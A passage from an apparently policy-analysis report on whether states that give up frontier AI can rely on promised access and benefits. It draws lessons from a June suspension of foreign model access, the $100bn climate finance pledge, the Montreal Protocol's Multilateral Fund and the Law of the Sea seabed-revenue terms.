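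The research most relevant to a renouncing state is Stanford FSI's memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which came out of a workshop held by Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 17 June. It considers an exchange similar to the one proposed for renouncing states, in which the United States would offer assured access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. According to the memo, other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust, assurances matter less than the leverage each side has over the other. The exchange looks most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it is unclear what leverage other countries would have.

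The workshop met five days after the order, so its participants may have been gloomier than they would be now. But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the order, warned that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis.

The memo also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because providers will then find other suppliers or markets. This differs from the first section's worked example, where leverage faded with time. A penalty that works only once can still sustain a deal, as the permanent return to racing does in Stafford and Trager's model, but only against breaches serious enough to justify it. If access is worth 10 a year to a state, it loses about 0.5 from an 18-day interruption. No sensible government would restart a frontier programme or permanently cut off its minerals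 over a loss that small. A provider that knows this can repeatedly interrupt and restore access. To discourage that, a renouncing state would need smaller penalties that it could use repeatedly.

### Offers of access since June

At the summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models, mainly for cyber defence. The G7 Research Group later described it as a reported initiative. Such a scheme would widen access, but if the US government decides who is trusted, it can also withdraw its approval later.

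The American AI Exports Program is further along. Companies submitted 78 applications to sell packages of chips, data, models and applications abroad with US government support, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In August GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) judged that the programme was still in its inception phase. Government support for a sale does not guarantee uninterrupted service. Putting the computers in the buyer's country would not guarantee it either, because American export controls generally apply to the technology and the company wherever the servers are, as Abdillahi notes.

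Allies have meanwhile made commitments of their own. In late June, when the White House was still restricting Europe's access to frontier AI, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases.

Washington may soon ask for more. Reuters, in an August report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), described a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft would bar countries from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The apparent target is China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. The draft was undated, and Reuters could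 not establish whether the department would send it or change it first. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the wording never mentions China and could also cover a joint AI effort by, say, Europe, Japan and South Korea. Such an effort would help protect those countries against another suspension. A state that gave it up to stay in Pax Silica would lose leverage, and the benefit Reuters describes for members, a share in investment opportunities, is worth much less than assured access.

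Turning to China would not remove the risk, since Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. Access to hardware can be restricted too. According to Brookings, the United States imposed a licence requirement in 2025 on sales to China of the H20, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and later reversed the decision. Such a rule stops new deliveries but leaves the buyer with the chips it already has, whereas the June order took away the whole service at once.

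### How far the inference holds

The June order broke no treaty, and the United States had not promised anyone these two models. The models had been available for three days, so few institutions relied on them, and older Claude models kept running. The government may also have had good reason to act. Mayer Brown criticized the order's legal basis but accepted that public reports about the models' abilities gave some factual support to the fear of foreign military intelligence use. A president bound by a treaty might have acted more narrowly, or at least called allies first.

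The suspension ended quickly, which is mildly encouraging. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides had signalled they wanted to resolve the dispute quickly. He wrote that the government wanted this because a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Macron appealed to much the same self-interest.

The suspension had little to do with the foreigners who lost access. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Whatever the true motive, nobody has suggested that Washington was trying to cheat Kenya or France. The theories of commitment described earlier concern a provider that weighs the gain from breaking its promise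 against what the recipient can do in return, so the leverage they recommend is less useful when the provider acts for unrelated reasons and doesn't consider the recipient's response.

The suspension gives some reason for worry. The United States was able and willing to stop foreign access without notice, on evidence it did not publish, and it restored access for its own institutions first. But one short episode cannot show how often it would do so under a treaty.

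### What a treaty would have to say about emergencies

A treaty on access could hardly forbid suspensions, because plans to prevent dangerous AI need someone who can switch a model off, and the provider will often be the first to learn of a danger. But if the provider alone decides what counts as an emergency, it can end the benefits whenever it likes without formally breaking its promise. War on the Rocks recommends a narrow emergency power for American law, with written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review. A treaty could adopt all four safeguards, with some changes.

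Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down in June. If the evidence were set out in a written finding, someone would have to review it. Sending the details of a security weakness to every member state might spread the danger, so a small panel of experts with security clearance would probably have to examine them on the members' behalf. The panel would need to rule within days, given what happened to the Legion lawsuit.

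The treaty would have to limit both the length of each suspension and the total days of suspension in a year. A 14-day limit on each suspension would have ended the June order four days early, but if the provider could renew suspensions freely, it could extend them indefinitely without an annual limit.

The June order looks weakest on proportionality, since the stated legal concern was military intelligence in a few countries but the ban covered all foreigners. A treaty could require the provider to restrict its own citizens on the same terms, except those repairing the fault, so that a false emergency would hurt them too. This happened by accident in June because Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from foreign ones, and the Americans' loss of access probably hastened the settlement. A treaty could also require the provider to keep an older model running, as Anthropic did. Reserves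 of models or computing power, or joint ownership of a model, might make up for some of the lost access.

The treaty could also make the provider pay for lost days even when the emergency is genuine. At 10 a year, an 18-day suspension would cost it about 0.5, perhaps out of money already in escrow. A provider facing a serious danger would gladly pay that, but one trying to pressure a recipient might too, so the charge would have to rise with each further suspension.

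If a suspension lasts longer than a set number of days, the renouncing state should be free to resume its own frontier work. This is a credible remedy for a year-long suspension if the state has kept enough capacity to restart, but it would not help in a three-week one. For short interruptions, the state would have to rely on the panel, the payments, and the provider's willingness to accept a ruling that a model it considers dangerous must go back online.

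## The 100-billion-dollar climate finance pledge

A provider can also fall short without suspending anything, by paying late or by counting its payments so generously that recipients dispute whether it has really paid. Both happened after rich countries promised poorer ones 100 billion dollars a year to deal with climate change.

### From Copenhagen to 2025

The pledge dates from December 2009, when the *Copenhagen Accord* was negotiated at the UN climate conference. In it, developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 for the needs of developing countries. The money would come from "a wide variety of sources, public and private", and the promise assumed "meaningful mitigation actions", or real efforts to cut emissions. The United States and 24 other countries negotiated the text in the last days of the conference. Tuvalu, Sudan, Bolivia and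 Venezuela opposed it, and the full conference only took note of it, according to SourceWatch's *Copenhagen Accord*. A year later, in Cancún, the parties to the UN climate convention put the goal into a formal decision.

The wording is loose in several places. The donors committed to a goal, which is weaker than committing to pay. Mobilising money can mean persuading a private bank to lend it. Because the donors would act jointly, no single country owed a particular sum.

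In 2015, five years before the deadline, developed countries said they intended to continue the goal through 2025. The *International Climate Finance Goals Tracker* from NRDC, an American environmental group, describes this extension as part of the grand bargain that secured the Paris Agreement.

### What the OECD counted

Since 2015 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has tallied climate finance at the donors' request. It counts four kinds of money: donor governments' direct grants and loans, their share of what development banks and climate funds provide, export credits, and private investment that public money helped attract. The total was 52.4 billion dollars in 2013 and 80.4 billion in 2019, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2022* (2024). The newest figures,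 for 2023 and 2024, come from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

| Year | Public money and export credits (billion dollars) | Private money (billion dollars) | Total (billion dollars) | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70.2 | 13.1 | 83.3 | 16.7 short |
| 2021 | 75.2 | 14.4 | 89.6 | 10.4 short |
| 2022 | 94.1 | 21.9 | 115.9 | 15.9 over |
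| 2023 | 109.9 | 22.9 | 132.8 | 32.8 over |
| 2024 | 106.2 | 30.5 | 136.7 | 36.7 over |

Donors missed the target in 2020 and 2021. By the OECD's count, they reached it in 2022, two years late, and exceeded it in 2023 and 2024. The goal expired at the end of 2025, but the OECD will not have figures for that year before 2027.

The average over the five years in the table is about 112 billion a year, so in a sense the donors made up the shortfall. Recipients can fairly answer that the promise was for each year and that inflation had reduced its value. US consumer prices rose by about 46% between 2009 and 2024, so the 2024 total was worth roughly 93 billion in 2009 dollars.

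The 2022 total was $26.3 billion higher than the year before, the largest yearly rise on record. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Seven charts showing how the $100bn climate-finance goal was met*, traced about half of the rise to development banks that governments own jointly. Private investment also rose sharply. Among individual donors, the United States contributed by far the most to the rise. Its direct climate aid had stalled under President Trump, then more than tripled in President Biden's second year. An American election therefore affected when poorer countries received what some forty donors had promised them. In Trump's second term, direct American climate aid has almost disappeared.

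### The dispute over what counts

Most of the public money is in loans. According to the OECD, loans made up 63.6 billion dollars, or 69%, of public climate finance in 2022, and grants made up 25.6 billion, or 28%. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that the loan share was 73% in 2023 and 67% in 2024. The tally includes the full face value of each loan, even though the borrower has to repay it.

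Without private money, donors would have reached 100 billion in 2023 instead of 2022, and the total would have fallen slightly in 2024. The Copenhagen text plainly allows private sources, so counting them seems fair. But donors can't spend private money as they choose, and investors prefer projects that earn a return. That may be one reason low-income countries received only 9.6 billion in 2024, less than in 2022, while the total grew by a fifth.

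Critics also complain that donors relabelled aid they were already giving. The Copenhagen text refers to "new and additional resources" without saying what they should be additional to. In *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’*, Gabbatiss (2024) reports an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that yearly public climate funding had grown by 94.2 billion over two decades, of which about 27 billion came from existing aid.

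Donors also decide how much of a project's cost to count as climate finance. If climate is a significant but secondary aim, some count 30% and others as much as 100%.

The charity Oxfam has tried to exclude all this from its own estimates. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) counts grants in full but only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. It counts only part of the funding for projects with a secondary climate aim, and excludes private investment, export credits, guarantees and share purchases. On this basis, it estimates that donors provided 31 to 42.5 billion dollars in 2023 and 32.5 to 44.5 billion in 2024, between a quarter and a third of the official totals. Oxfam had put the 2022 figure at 28 to 35 billion.

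The OECD measures how much money donors raised, while Oxfam estimates what that money cost them. Kowalzig and colleagues do not accuse the OECD of miscounting. Oxfam's figure is the better guide to whether the donors made a sacrifice, but it probably understates what recipients gained. A loan that costs the lender nothing can still save a poor country a lot of money if commercial banks would charge it far more.

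### One loan, two values

Take an invented loan of 100 million dollars to a lower-middle-income country. The interest rate is 1%, and the whole sum falls due after ten years. The gift within a loan, its grant element $g$, is the part of the amount lent that the repayments don't cover once they are discounted to today's value:

$$g = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{R_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $L$ is the amount lent, $R_t$ the repayment in year $t$, $T$ the length of the loan in years and $r$ the discount rate. Suppose borrowing the money costs the lender 4% a year, including a margin for the risk of default. The ten interest payments of 1 million are then worth 8.1 million today, and the final 100 million is worth 67.6 million. Together they come to 75.7 million, so the lender has in effect given away 24.3 million, although the official tally records 100 million.

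| Interest rate | Discount rate | Today's value of repayments (million dollars) | Grant equivalent (million dollars) | Counted at face value (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 75.7 | 24.3 | 100 |
| 1% | 7% | 57.9 | 42.1 | 100 |
| 5% | 4% | 108.1 | −8.1 | 100 |

The second row uses the fixed 7% rate that the OECD applies to such countries when it calculates grant equivalents for its aid statistics. This rate makes the same loan look much more generous. In the third row, the lender charges 5% and expects a profit, yet the loan still adds 100 million to the tally.

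Real loans vary about as widely. Kowalzig and colleagues put the average grant element of Japan's cheaper climate loans in 2024 at 41.9%, compared with 69.7% by the OECD's method. For the World Bank's main lending arm, they found −4.6%, meaning the lender could expect a small profit. Under the Paris Agreement, donors may report grant equivalents, but they have resisted making this compulsory.

### Why no single donor broke the pledge

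The world missed a target in 2020, but it is impossible to name the country that broke its promise, because the donors never divided the bill. Gabbatiss found that the United States supplied about 15% of the donors' public climate finance in 2021 and 2022, or roughly 12 billion dollars a year. It produces nearly half of the donors' combined economic output, so a division by output would have assigned it around 45 billion. Japan supplied a fifth of the money with less than a tenth of the output, though mostly as loans. A division by past emissions or by population would give other shortfalls, and the United States had agreed to none of these rules. (The fund for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by contrast, assigns each donor a share.)

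Many donors did set their own targets. According to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) and its sources, Germany missed its target amid budget cuts, while Britain and France exceeded theirs. These national targets were easier to check than the joint one, but each government could choose a lower target next time.

The parties never agreed on a definition of climate finance. The Paris Agreement doesn't define "developed countries", so the OECD drew up its own list of donors. Each donor reports its own spending and largely decides what qualifies, although the OECD corrects for double counting.

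Donors suffered political damage but faced no penalty for missing the target. The delay caused resentment and made developing countries doubt later promises, according to Axios' *Industrialized countries meet $100B climate finance pledge, two years late* (2024). That may have made later talks harder, but it did not oblige any finance ministry to pay the missing 27 billion.

Even a government that meant to pay could not bind its successors, because most direct climate finance comes from aid budgets, which national parliaments approve each year. This is a common form of time inconsistency. One minister wins praise at a summit by promising money for 2020, and a different minister has to find it in 2020, when voters want it spent at home.

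Slow reporting also helped the donors. The OECD published the total for 2021 in November 2023 and the total for 2022 in May 2024. For more than a year after each of those years ended, recipients could suspect a shortfall but had no official figure to confront the donors with.

### The 300-billion-dollar goal

In November 2024 governments agreed on a successor to the pledge, of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". They also called on "all actors" to raise finance from all sources to 1.3 trillion dollars a year by the same date. Because that call is addressed to everyone, no particular party owes the larger sum.

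The new goal fixed few of the old pledge's problems. It does not divide the 300 billion among donors or define what share developed countries must provide to count as leading. There is no penalty for missing it, and parliaments still vote on the money. Oxfam and CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) found that it has no actionable provisions on the heavy reliance on loans. A UN committee will assess progress every two years, but its first report is not due until 2028.

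The agreement did settle one question of counting, and this makes the target easier to reach. For the old goal, the OECD counted only the part of the development banks' climate lending that it could attribute to developed countries. For the new one, governments may count all of it, including the part attributable to China, India and other developing countries. In 2024 the difference was 20.8 billion in public money and 6.6 billion in private money, so the new rule would have raised that year's total from 136.7 to about 164 billion without anyone paying more. From that higher base, finance has to grow by about 5.6% a year to reach 300 billion in 2035, instead of 7.4%.

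One advantage of relying on the banks is that their lending doesn't stop when one parliament cuts its aid budget, because they lend from capital that governments have already paid in and money they borrow on the markets. The Trump administration ended nearly all direct American climate aid but has kept the country's stake in the banks, and Gabbatiss notes that much climate finance will remain attributable to the United States as long as the banks keep funding climate projects. However, the largest shareholders can press a bank to change its priorities.

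The outlook for direct aid in 2026 is poor. Most donors' multi-year pledges ran out in 2025, and by November 2026 only five countries had announced new ones. Britain was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had not announced new plans, and nobody expects any from the United States. Gabbatiss calculates that pledged public finance has dropped from around 40 billion dollars a year to under 12 billion. Part of this gap may close, because governments can pay without having pledged. But pledges were a fair guide to payments last time, since direct finance in 2024 was close to what donors had pledged.

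Developing countries pressed the point at the UN climate conference in Antalya that month. Bangladesh's environment minister, Abdul Awal Mintoo, urged rich countries to honour the new goal but complained that the contribution "was not obligatory on anybody" (Xinhua, *COP31 delegates call for urgent climate finance, justice for developing nations*, 2026). The Paris Agreement does oblige developed countries to provide finance, but it doesn't set an amount that any one of them must pay. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the conference failed to agree on its main political text, which lacked clear language on scaling up finance or curbing fossil fuels, and left undecided a proposed target of 120 billion dollars for adapting to climate change.

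### How far the comparison with AI holds

Developing countries did not surrender a rival capability in return for the $100 billion. They kept their power stations and their freedom to build more, and rich countries needed their consent again for the Paris Agreement in 2015 and the new finance goal in 2024. A state that gives up frontier AI makes its main concession once, at the start. Donors paid late even though recipients still had some leverage, so a provider of AI benefits might be less reliable still toward a state that cannot restart its frontier AI program.

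Promises of AI benefits may, however, be easier to keep. Climate finance costs taxpayers money and its benefits are spread widely, whereas a company that already runs an AI model can often serve another country for much less than the service is worth there. The climate donors did eventually reach their target, so the case is evidence of delay and disputes over what counted, more than of outright default.

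The disputes over how to count climate finance would recur almost unchanged with AI. Suppose a treaty promises a state 10 billion dollars a year in "AI benefits". The provider could count online access to its models at list price, even if running them cost it only 3 billion. It could also count data centres that its companies already planned to build there, and relabel some existing aid. Each step has a counterpart in the counting of climate finance, and the treaty would permit all three unless it defined the benefit. A promise of a fixed quantity of computing power would be easier to check, but it would lose value as the frontier advanced, much as the 100 billion lost value to inflation. A fixed share of the provider's AI revenue would keep pace better, provided that the treaty also defined revenue.

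Japan's record suggests that a provider might keep funding benefits that win contracts for its own companies. More than 80% of Japan's climate finance in 2021 and 2022 was loans, including 7.6 billion dollars for eight rail and metro systems in Asia, and many of its projects require the borrower to hire Japanese companies. The American programme for exporting packages of AI technology has a similar commercial logic. Benefits of this kind may well be the most likely to last, but the recipient pays for them, so they are weak compensation for giving up a frontier programme.

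Late figures would hurt a renouncing state more than they hurt climate recipients. In the first section's worked example, a state that waited two years for the figures, as climate recipients did, would lose three-quarters of its chance of a successful restart before it learned of a first-year shortfall. The accounts would be useful to the state only if they appeared within months and came from an auditor that does not work at the provider's request. A shortfall of about 17%, like the one in 2020, would call for a small automatic penalty, and so would a short suspension of access.

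## Benefits written into treaties: the ozone fund and the deep seabed

The climate donors never settled how much each of them owed, but two older treaties were more specific. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rich countries pay assigned shares into a fund for poorer ones, and they have paid most of what they owed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 promised developing countries part of the revenue from mining the deep seabed, along with the technology to mine it themselves. Negotiators removed or weakened most of those terms in 1994, and no developing country has received any mining revenue.

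### How the ozone fund works

The Montreal Protocol first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and halons, which went into fire extinguishers. Article 5 gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year. Diplomats call them Article 5 countries. China and India stayed out at first and wanted money and technology in return for joining. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

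The Fund mostly gives grants. It covers "incremental costs", the extra money a country spends because it gives up the chemicals, typically to convert something like a refrigerator factory. The newest group of chemicals is the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. For these, the Multilateral Fund (2025) also lists the profits lost when a chemical plant closes, compensation for its workers and payments for patents. A state that closed an AI laboratory could list very similar costs.

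Each donor's share follows the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. In the first three years, no donor's share could exceed 25%, and developing countries owed nothing. Brazil, for example, had a 1.45% share on the UN scale but was listed at zero in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex X*, which lists the first contributions. Anyone can work out how much a donor has underpaid.

The Fund's total is less secure, because all the parties negotiate it every three years, after an expert panel estimates what developing countries will need to comply. The Fund is therefore only partly a dividend locked in by treaty, since the rules fix who pays and who receives but not the amount.

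The Executive Committee, a board of seven developing countries and seven other countries, approves the spending. In 2026 the developing members include Brazil, India and Lesotho, and the others include the United States, Japan and France, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Protocol. If the board can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. This rule prevents donors from redefining what counts as support on their own, as climate donors largely could, and prevents recipients from voting themselves more money.

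Decisions are slow when each side has a veto, though. When the parties agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs, they asked the board for guidelines on eligible costs within two years. The board finished them in December 2024, about six years late, and left some questions open. It approved projects under interim rules, but a recipient that has already given something up could suffer badly from a six-year argument over what it is owed.

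### Payments and shortfalls

Donors pledged 5.14 billion dollars from 1991 to 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By May 2025 the Fund's income had reached 5.06 billion, about 98% of the amount pledged. That income includes interest, so donors had paid somewhat less than 98%. But even if interest made up 10% of the income, donors would have paid about 89% of their pledges, and some of the 2025 money was not yet due.

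Donors paid more slowly at the start. During 1996, they still owed 12.3% of their contributions for 1991 to 1993 (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex VIII*). Some of the unpaid money was scheduled for later. Britain had paid 4.4 million dollars of its 13.8 million share by March 1993, and a minister told Parliament that the rest would follow by the 1995–96 financial year, on a timetable from the Fund's managers (Hansard (1993)). But of the 64.7 million dollars outstanding for 1991 to 1995, the Fund expected to receive only 1.4 million. Former Soviet states, whose economies had collapsed, owed much of the outstanding money. Assigning shares makes it clear who owes what, but it doesn't ensure that insolvent governments pay.

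The bigger risk to recipients is that donors agree on too small a total, even if they then pay it in full. The Multilateral Fund lists a budget of 540 million dollars for 2021 to 2023, the same as for 1997 to 1999, although US prices had risen by about 80% in between. Of the 540 million, 475 million was new money, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*. The pandemic also delayed agreement on the budget until July 2022, when the three years were half over.

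The parties raised the budget to 965 million dollars for 2024 to 2026, the largest so far. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they cut it to 695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only 360 million is new and 335 million is left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The expert panel had estimated the need at between 1.23 and 1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)), so the whole package is 57% of the lower figure. The Secretariat called it adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect real needs, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports.

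In May 2025 the Fund held 594 million dollars that it had not allocated, and the donors reasonably argued that it should use this money before asking for more. But the long dispute over HFC guidelines probably contributed to this balance. If so, recipients are getting less new money partly because the Fund's board took so long to decide how to spend what it already had.

### When support fails: Article 5, paragraphs 5 to 7

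The Protocol also gives developing countries some protection if the money or technology doesn't arrive. In paragraph 5 of Article 5, rich countries accepted that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of" the promised financial cooperation and technology transfer.

Under paragraph 6, a country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the support was inadequate may notify the Secretariat in writing. The Secretariat must immediately pass the notice to all parties, who must consider it at their next meeting and decide on appropriate action. Under paragraph 7, nobody may use the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against that country until the meeting decides, or for longer if the meeting so chooses. That procedure can lead to a formal caution or the suspension of some treaty rights.

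A country can count on this protection for at most about a year, because the parties normally meet annually. The donors who withheld the money are among the parties that judge the complaint, and the parties don't have to find the missing money. The country also has to show that lack of support was the real cause of its failure to comply. Even so, a donor that underpays has to expect that more ozone-destroying chemicals will enter the air and that it will have trouble punishing the country responsible.

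The threat was believable because developing countries could keep a factory running until its conversion was paid for. The Fund releases money for larger national plans in instalments, and a country applying for the next instalment has to report how it used the last one. Fearon found this kind of gradual exchange less likely to break down.

An AI treaty could borrow all three paragraphs. A state that gave up frontier AI and didn't receive its promised benefits would notify the other parties, who could not sanction it for resuming frontier work, at least until they had met. Such a clause would be nearly worthless to a state with no chips or engineers left, but worth much more to one still halfway through closing its programme.

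### Why the donors kept paying

Most of this came from the donors' self-interest, not the treaty's wording. CFCs damage the same ozone layer wherever they are released, and a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer in the donors' own countries, so a donor that underfunded the Fund would have harmed its own citizens. China and India mattered for the same reason, since their growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled much of what the rich countries had achieved.

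The Fund also cost donors little. Pledges averaged about 147 million dollars a year across all donors, and 35 years of pledges total roughly 5% of one year's climate finance goal. Chemical companies in the donor countries had substitutes to sell, and in some uses, such as cleaning electronic parts, manufacturers found methods that cost no more than the old ones. The Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries another reason to join.

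Technology is still helping countries cut HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first reduction targets, that world production and use peaked in 2023, and that the development of less harmful alternatives has sped up. The Fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for only 174.5 million dollars, an average of about 1.9 million. Sums that small are unlikely to have changed a large economy's choices without affordable alternatives.

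The ozone fund's donors needed the recipients' agreement repeatedly, which would be hard to reproduce with AI. The cuts covered CFCs, then their temporary replacements, HCFCs, and later HFCs, and each new round gave developing countries another chance to ask for money. A state that has given up frontier AI may never be asked for anything else, and so may have no further chance to bargain.

The cost to recipients was also temporary. Once a factory makes refrigerators without CFCs at a competitive price, its owner has little reason to go back and needs no further compensation. The recipient is therefore owed less as its leverage fades. A state that gives up frontier AI also loses leverage over time, but its losses may grow every year as the technology advances.

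### What Part XI promised

The Law of the Sea negotiators were dividing up wealth that nobody had yet produced. In the 1970s, mining companies expected to collect potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep ocean floor. Part XI of the 1982 Convention made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the common heritage of mankind. A new International Seabed Authority would license miners, share the proceeds with particular regard to developing countries, and run its own mining company, the Enterprise.

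The financial terms were exact. A miner would pay $1 million a year from the day its contract took effect. Once production began, it could pay either a royalty of 5% of the metal's value, rising to 12% after ten years, or a lower royalty plus 35% to 70% of its net proceeds, depending on the mine's stage and profitability. Under the royalty-only option, a mine producing metal worth $1 billion a year would have owed $50 million a year at first and $120 million later.

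If the Enterprise could not obtain suitable technology on the open market, the Authority could require a miner to transfer the technology it was using, on fair and reasonable commercial terms. Developing countries had a similar right to technology when they applied to mine sites that the Authority had reserved. The Authority obtained these sites by requiring each applicant to propose two areas of equal estimated value and keeping one. Member states were also to finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and guarantees.

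The United States voted against the Convention and, like Britain and West Germany, did not sign it. President Reagan objected mainly to Part XI. In March 1983 he announced that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, and he claimed a 200-mile economic zone, as the Convention allows. Developing countries had accepted generous rights of passage for foreign ships as part of a package that included the seabed terms. The United States took the navigation rules and the economic zone without accepting the seabed terms.

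### The 1994 Agreement

By November 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Almost all were developing countries without the capital or equipment to mine the deep sea. The UN secretary-general had been holding talks on a compromise since 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the resulting Agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The Agreement officially "implements" Part XI, but it prevails wherever the two conflict.

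| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | royalty of 5%, later 12%, or a lower royalty plus 35–70% of net proceeds | no rates; future rates should resemble those for mining on land |
| Yearly fee | 1 million dollars from the start of the contract | nothing until commercial production, then a sum the Authority sets |
| Technology | miners must supply it on request if the open market cannot | buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the Authority may ask miners to help |
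| The Enterprise's first mine | members provide loans and guarantees | members have no duty to pay |
| Limits on output | a ceiling, to protect countries that mine the same metals on land | no ceiling |

The duty to share revenue fairly and the reserved sites survived. But a government can no longer look up what it is owed, because the members of the Authority have to agree on the rates and on a formula for distribution. Industrial states also gained enough votes in the Authority's council to block terms they dislike.

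So far the Authority has had no mining revenue to distribute, because nobody has mined the international seabed commercially. Developing countries have received some training for their scientists and engineers, which companies exploring the seabed must provide. The loss of the yearly fee has cost these countries more than the loss of royalties. The Authority has signed about thirty exploration contracts, so the old fee of $1 million per contract would have brought in $30 million a year even without any mining. This estimate is probably too high, since fewer companies and governments would have signed at that price.

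### Was the rewriting a betrayal?

There is a good case that the 1994 revision of Part XI did not break a promise. The industrial states that objected to the original terms had never ratified them, so they did not break a promise of their own, and developing countries voted for the new terms. The old terms rested on 1970s forecasts of a mining boom that never came, and a 70% share of the proceeds was worth nothing if no mine was built. By 1994, governments had also become more sceptical of production quotas and public mining companies.

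The changes brought the states with money and ships into the Convention. Germany joined in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. For many coastal developing countries, general acceptance of their 200-mile economic zones was surely worth more than a share of nodules that might never be mined. Without a compromise, the industrial states might also have mined under their own laws, which several had already passed, leaving the Authority with no one to license.

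The rewriting was possible because the recipients needed the industrial states to mine, while the industrial states could, at least in principle, mine alone. In the ozone case the recipients had the leverage, because rich countries could not protect the ozone layer if China and India went on producing CFCs. A state that gives up frontier AI will probably be closer to the seabed case once its programme has closed. It can improve its chances of receiving the promised benefits by requiring the provider to ratify, and preferably to deliver something, before it closes any part of the programme.

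### American licences outside the system

The compromise was mainly meant to win over the United States, but it never did. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has not approved it or the Convention. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine nodules in the Pacific. In January 2026 the responsible agency changed its rules so that companies could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

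The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, and the Chinese government objected that no country may license mining there on its own. The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that a treaty it has not joined cannot take that freedom away. Whichever side is right about the law, a company that mines under an American permit will owe the Authority no royalty.

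The 1980 law originally came with a tax on seabed minerals of about 0.75% of their value. The money was to go into a trust fund for sharing revenue with other countries under a future treaty, but the tax expired in 1990 before anyone had mined. Trump's order asked officials to look into the feasibility of an international benefit-sharing mechanism, but the United States would choose the terms. The equivalent for a promised AI dividend would be a provider that moves its most profitable models to a country outside the treaty.

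### Three ways to share AI revenue

AI companies already have large revenues, so an AI dividend would not have to wait for an industry to appear. The dividend's value would depend heavily on what the treaty based it on. Suppose a hypothetical developer has yearly revenue of 40 billion dollars, a yearly profit of 10 billion and a market value of 200 billion. A treaty could give renouncing states 1 billion a year, 10% of the developer's reported profit, or 10% of its shares. The table shows the yearly income from each option, in billions of dollars at first-year prices, if revenue and profit both grow tenfold in ten years and the developer normally pays half its profit to shareholders.

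| Promise | First year | Ten years later, if nothing erodes it | Ten years later, after erosion | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | prices rose by 3% a year |
| 10% of reported profit | 1 | 10 | 3 | the developer paid 70 billion in licence fees to a related company |
| 10% of shares | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | free new shares halved the stake, and dividends fell to a tenth of profit |

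The fixed sum is the easiest to check, and linking it to a price index would protect it from inflation. Its main weakness is that recipients don't share in the developer's growth. As the developer's profit rises, the payment falls from the equivalent of a tenth of that profit to a hundredth. But a provider has less reason to default on a payment that becomes trivial, so this may well be the promise most likely to last.

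A share of profit grows if AI profits boom, but the developer decides much of what counts as profit. It can lower the figure by paying a related company for the right to use its own models, or by spending everything it earns on new data centres. It may also have no profit. In early 2025, some leading AI developers were reportedly operating at a loss, as Dennis and colleagues noted. A profit share from such a developer would pay nothing in the first years, when the renouncing states could still restart their programmes.

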